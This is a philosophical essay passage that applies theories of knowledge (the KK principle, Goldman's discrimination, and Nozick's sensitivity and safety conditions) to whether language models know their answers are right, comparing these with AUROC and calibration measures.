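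However, people can also apply the rule to things they believe but don't know. Suppose Mr Magoo can judge the height of trees to within five inches. When he looks at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall and concludes that he knows this. He might easily have drawn the same conclusion from looking at a 98-inch tree, and it would have been false, because he could then have known only that the tree was at least 93 inches tall. If knowledge requires that one couldn't easily have been wrong, he doesn't know that he knows the 100-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall.

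Das and Salow reply that only mistakes with the same basis should count. Mr Magoo's actual conclusion starts from something he knows, while the mistaken one would start from something he merely believes. If these are different bases, the possible mistake doesn't count. They accept that ordinary intuition doesn't settle how to distinguish bases, but they argue that we must distinguish them the same way for every kind of inference.

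A model could follow Das and Salow's rule by adding "I know this" to every answer it believes. If they are right, the model could know that it knows the answers it knows, even though it would add the same words to its mistakes. Under the KK principle, anyone who knows something knows that they know it, but someone who doesn't know something may not realize that they don't. The principle therefore doesn't by itself require a model's confidence to discriminate between right and wrong answers.

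## Sensitivity, safety and telling one question from another

Das and Salow's rule would let a model know that it knows an answer even though it also reports knowing the answers it gets wrong. Other philosophers set a stricter standard, because they think knowing something requires telling it apart from what might have been true instead. The classic example comes from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976).

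Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in plain view and tells his son it is a barn. We would normally say he knows this. But suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at a real barn. His belief is still true and his evidence is the same, but most people would now deny that he knows, because he would have taken a facade for a barn too.

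Goldman argues that people know something only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant alternative in which it is false. He calls this discrimination. It concerns a single belief and the situations in which it would have been false, whereas AUROC measures how confidence varies over a whole set of answers.

It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant. Facades in Henry's own district seem relevant, but facades in Sweden probably aren't. Goldman leaves open whether there is always a correct answer. He is attracted to the view that the answer partly depends on which possibilities we have in mind when we say that someone knows something.

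Not every possible mistake rules out knowledge, either. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. He would also mistake a wolf for a dog, and wolves often visit this field, but he still knows that the dachshund is a dog because a wolf would look quite different to him. Sam recognises Judy in the street but would have mistaken her twin Trudy for her. His eyes register the difference between the twins' eyebrows, but he doesn't use it to recognise Judy, so he doesn't know that it is her.

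This account doesn't require the knower to have reasons. Goldman points out that we are tempted to say an electric-eye door "knows" someone is coming, because it reacts differently when someone is there, but that it would be very odd to say the door has good evidence.

### Sensitivity and safety

In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988, first published in 1981), Nozick replaces the list of relevant alternatives with one condition, now called sensitivity: the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. If the object in front of Henry weren't a barn, it might well be a facade, and he would still believe it was a barn, so his belief isn't sensitive. If the only facades are in another country, his belief is sensitive, and he may know.

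Nozick also requires that the person would still believe the truth if circumstances were slightly different. Suppose newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One reader sees only the report and believes it, but would have believed the denials if they had seen them. On Nozick's view, this reader doesn't know that the dictator is dead.

A later condition, safety, requires that one could not easily have been wrong. Beddor defines both conditions relative to the method that produced the belief:

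- **Sensitivity:** in the nearest situations where *p* is false and the person uses the same method to judge whether *p*, the person does not believe *p*.
- **Safety:** in the nearest situations where the person believes *p* by the same method, *p* is true.

Neither sensitivity nor safety implies the other, though they may look like the same condition stated in two directions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example of a belief that is sensitive but not safe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to be right. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. It isn't safe, because in another nearby situation she believes a false reading.

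### The belief that an answer is right

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra" and believes that its answer is right. The answer would have been wrong if the capital were somewhere else, or if the model had written "Sydney".

If Australia had made Melbourne its capital, the model's training text would have reflected that, and the model would probably have answered "Melbourne". Its belief that Canberra is the capital is therefore sensitive. To find out whether it can tell that its answer is right, we also need to know how confident it would have been if it had wrongly answered "Sydney".

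The constant predictor would have given 0.7 whether the answer was right or wrong. A confidence of 0.7 may be too low to count as a belief, but we can extend sensitivity to confidence by requiring that the confidence would have been clearly lower if the answer had been wrong. The constant predictor fails this condition on every answer.

A model that is right 99.9% of the time and always believes itself right also fails the sensitivity condition. But its beliefs are nearly safe, because they are rarely false. How nearly depends on the definition of safety. Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false beliefs in nearby situations, so if a rare mistake could just as easily have affected any answer, arguably none of these beliefs is safe. Duncan Pritchard allows a few false beliefs, as long as they don't occur in the very nearest situations.

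Both conditions are about what would have happened in other situations, but frequencies can illustrate the difference between them. The table compares this model with a cautious one that gets 70 of 100 answers right. The cautious model believes it is right about 35 of those 70 answers and about one of the 30 wrong ones.

| Model | Share of its beliefs that are false | Share of wrong answers it believes right |
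|---|---|---|
| Right 99.9% of the time, always believes itself right | 0.1% | 100% |
| Right 70% of the time, cautious | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The left-hand figure corresponds roughly to safety and the right-hand one to sensitivity. The cautious model is better at detecting its mistakes, but it makes so many that its beliefs about its answers are more often false.

Researchers can explore some nearby situations by changing a question slightly. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives an example in which a model solved a multiple-choice problem correctly. When given the same problem in seven other forms, the model chose a wrong option for three and gave no usable answer for two. If it would have believed itself right each time it chose a wrong option, its belief that its original answer was correct was true but not safe.

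### Different questions and different possibilities

AUROC compares answers that a model actually gave, usually to different questions, whereas sensitivity depends on whether the model's confidence in a particular answer would have been lower if that answer had been wrong. The model's actual wrong answers can stand in for this hypothetical case, much as a control group shows what would have happened to patients without a drug, but only if the right and wrong answers are otherwise alike. A high AUROC is therefore evidence of sensitivity only if whatever lowers confidence in the actual wrong answers would also have lowered confidence in the right answer, had it been wrong.

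The two-level predictor doesn't meet this condition. Its AUROC is 0.738 because more of the wrong answers are about chemistry. If one of its right geography answers had been wrong, its confidence would still have been 0.9, because the question would still have been about geography. Other features of a question can mislead in the same way. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) raises this concern about the length of the conversations its models scored, since longer conversations might both lower a model's confidence and be harder to judge.

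One response is to compare questions of equal difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests a confidence estimate that draws on a model's past attempts. Its AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of stated confidence overall, and 0.05 higher when comparing only questions solved by the same number of three other models. The study attributes this advantage to past attempts showing how hard a question is for this particular model. That information is useful, but it would have been the same whether or not the current attempt succeeded.

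Comparing a model's confidence in several answers to the same question comes closer to testing sensitivity, because the wrong answers show how confident the model is when it gets that question wrong. Confidence that depends only on the question fails this test, even if its AUROC over many questions is high.

In the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, information about a question's difficulty appeared early in a response, while information about whether that particular response was right was weaker and more concentrated near the end. A signal that appears before the model makes a mistake can hardly depend on that mistake, although it may show that one is likely.

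Even a high AUROC within a question doesn't guarantee sensitivity, which depends on the wrong answers the model could most easily have given. If most of the model's wrong answers are obvious nonsense, a predictor can get a high AUROC by detecting those and still miss the most likely mistake.

Another approach is to change a question so that the model is more likely to get it wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but on average the models rated the problems as easier with it. This tests sensitivity only indirectly, because the models rated difficulty rather than confidence in their answers, and an average can hide how the ratings changed when a particular answer went from right to wrong.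 But if the models had generally noticed their new mistakes, we would expect them to rate the problems as harder.

A low AUROC doesn't prove that a model's confidence is insensitive on every question, either. A model may be as confident when it gets obscure capitals wrong as when it gets Canberra right. But if quite different internal signals produce its confidence in the two cases, its mistakes may be like Oscar's about wolves, and it may still know that it is right about Canberra.

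### When there are no mistakes to detect

Suppose a model adds small numbers without mistakes and gives every answer a confidence of 1. Its Brier score is 0, the best possible. But its resolution is 0, the worst possible, because its accuracy never departs from the base rate of 1, and its AUROC is undefined because there are no wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues have to leave out questions with no wrong answers when they average within-question AUROC. A lack of errors would be a strange reason to conclude that the model can't know its sums are right.

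Sensitivity is hard to apply here, because 7 + 5 = 12 could not have been false. Bjerring and Gundersen, in *Higher-order knowledge and sensitivity*, note that on the standard theory of counterfactuals, every belief in a necessary truth is trivially sensitive, even a lucky guess. For the belief "this answer is right", we can avoid this problem by asking how confident the model would have been if it had written 13. If it would still have given a confidence of 1, its confidence is insensitive, although it has never made a mistake.

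Safety has a similar problem with necessary truths. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between believing that 42 × 17 = 714 and believing that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin picks the multiplication, which is correct. That belief could not have been false, but the person was lucky to pick it. Williamson and Pritchard therefore also treat a belief as unsafe if the same method could easily have produced a false belief in a different proposition. Tossing a coin fails this test, and the model passes it if its method is adding small numbers.

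A predictor may not pass if its method is to give every answer a confidence of 1. Suppose the model gets all 100 sums with small numbers right, and 60 of 100 sums with large numbers. One predictor gives a confidence of 1 to all 200 answers, and another gives 1 to the small sums and 0.6 to the large ones. Both give the small sums the same confidence, but over all the sums the first has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second 0.81. This suggests that only the second predictor's confidence in the small sums depends on the numbers being small, which helps make the model's answers reliable.

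So a model doesn't need to discriminate between right and wrong answers within a set where it makes no mistakes. But discrimination over a wider set can help show whether its confidence on the smaller set is more than a habit. The second predictor still isn't sensitive on the small sums, because it would have given 1 to a wrong answer too. If we think it knows its small sums are right, we have to reject sensitivity as a requirement for this kind of knowledge.

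### Objections to sensitivity

Melchior (2021) lists three main problems that give independent reason to doubt the requirement. They concern inductive knowledge, logical consequences and knowledge about one's own beliefs.

First, we seem to know many things by induction that we would have believed even if they had been false. Someone who left ice cubes in the sun hours ago knows that they have melted, but would have believed this even if they hadn't. A model's belief that it got a small sum right is similar if it rests on a perfect record on such sums.

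Sensitivity also implies that we can know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. I can know that I have hands, because I would have noticed if I had lost them. But I can't know that I am not a handless brain in a vat, because if I were one, I would still believe that I wasn't. Nozick accepted this consequence. Safety avoids it if such situations are remote enough, because then I could not easily have been wrong about either belief.

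The objection about one's own beliefs matters most for second-order knowledge. If my belief "I am not mistaken in believing that it is raining" were false, I would falsely believe that it was raining, and would presumably also believe that I was not mistaken. The belief therefore can't be sensitive. Sosa considers this objection conclusive.

Bjerring and Gundersen reply that people normally reach a different belief, "I believe that it is raining, and it is". They see the rain, notice that they believe it is raining, and combine the two. In the nearest situation where this combined belief is false, they would normally not believe that it was raining, so the combined belief is sensitive. Melchior objects that it would be odd if we could know this but not the weaker claim that we are not mistaken. Wallbridge (2016), in *Sensitivity and Higher-Order Knowledge*, argues that the original objection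 leaves out what the belief is based on, and that once this is included, the objection becomes the familiar problem about logical consequences.

The objection assumes that anyone who believes something also believes that they are not mistaken about it. This need not hold for a language model, which can write an answer and give it a confidence of 0.2. Its belief that an answer is right can therefore be sensitive, if it would have doubted the answer had it been wrong. The problem returns if we consider only the answers the model is confident in, because if one of those had been a confident mistake, the model would by definition have been confident in it.

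Safety has apparent counterexamples too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Neta and Rohrbaugh, in which someone drinks pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. Had the winner lost, they would have put a tasteless toxin in the water. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, but could easily have been wrong. Williamson can reply that drinking polluted water would have been a different basis for the belief. But the more finely we divide bases, the more easily any true belief counts as safe.

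### Perfect separation without the right belief

The overconfident predictor gives 0.99 to right answers and 0.95 to wrong ones. Suppose it would also have given 0.95 to any of its right answers if that answer had been wrong. Its confidence is then enough to tell whether an answer is right. But if a confidence above 0.9 counts as belief, the predictor would have believed the answer was right even if it had been wrong.

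Whether the model knows that its 70 right answers are right depends on what causes its belief. If a signal found only in right answers causes the belief in those cases, and something else causes it for wrong answers, the model is like Oscar, who takes both dachshunds and wolves for dogs but recognises them by different features. If the model would believe any answer it gave, and the signal only raises its confidence from 0.95 to 0.99, it is more like Sam, whose eyes register Judy's eyebrows but who doesn't use them to identify her. The small difference in confidence suggests the second explanation. Researchers could test this by suppressing the signal on right answers. If confidence fell only to 0.95, the belief would not depend on the signal.

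In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, a model's confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, so real models seem to use some of the information in their confidence. But this doesn't show that a model that answered a question would have declined to answer if its answer had been wrong.

Even a belief that depends on the right difference may not be knowledge. In another of Goldman's examples, Sam falls and hits his head, and from then on he identifies someone as Judy only if she has a mole above her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole that day. Sam can now tell Judy from her twin, but Goldman doubts that he knows which one he is seeing. Goldman concludes that such an ability must have an appropriate origin, though he admits he can't say exactly what this requires. Training on a record of right and wrong answers seems a more appropriate origin than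 a head injury, provided that the model learned about its own accuracy and not an accidental feature of the training questions.
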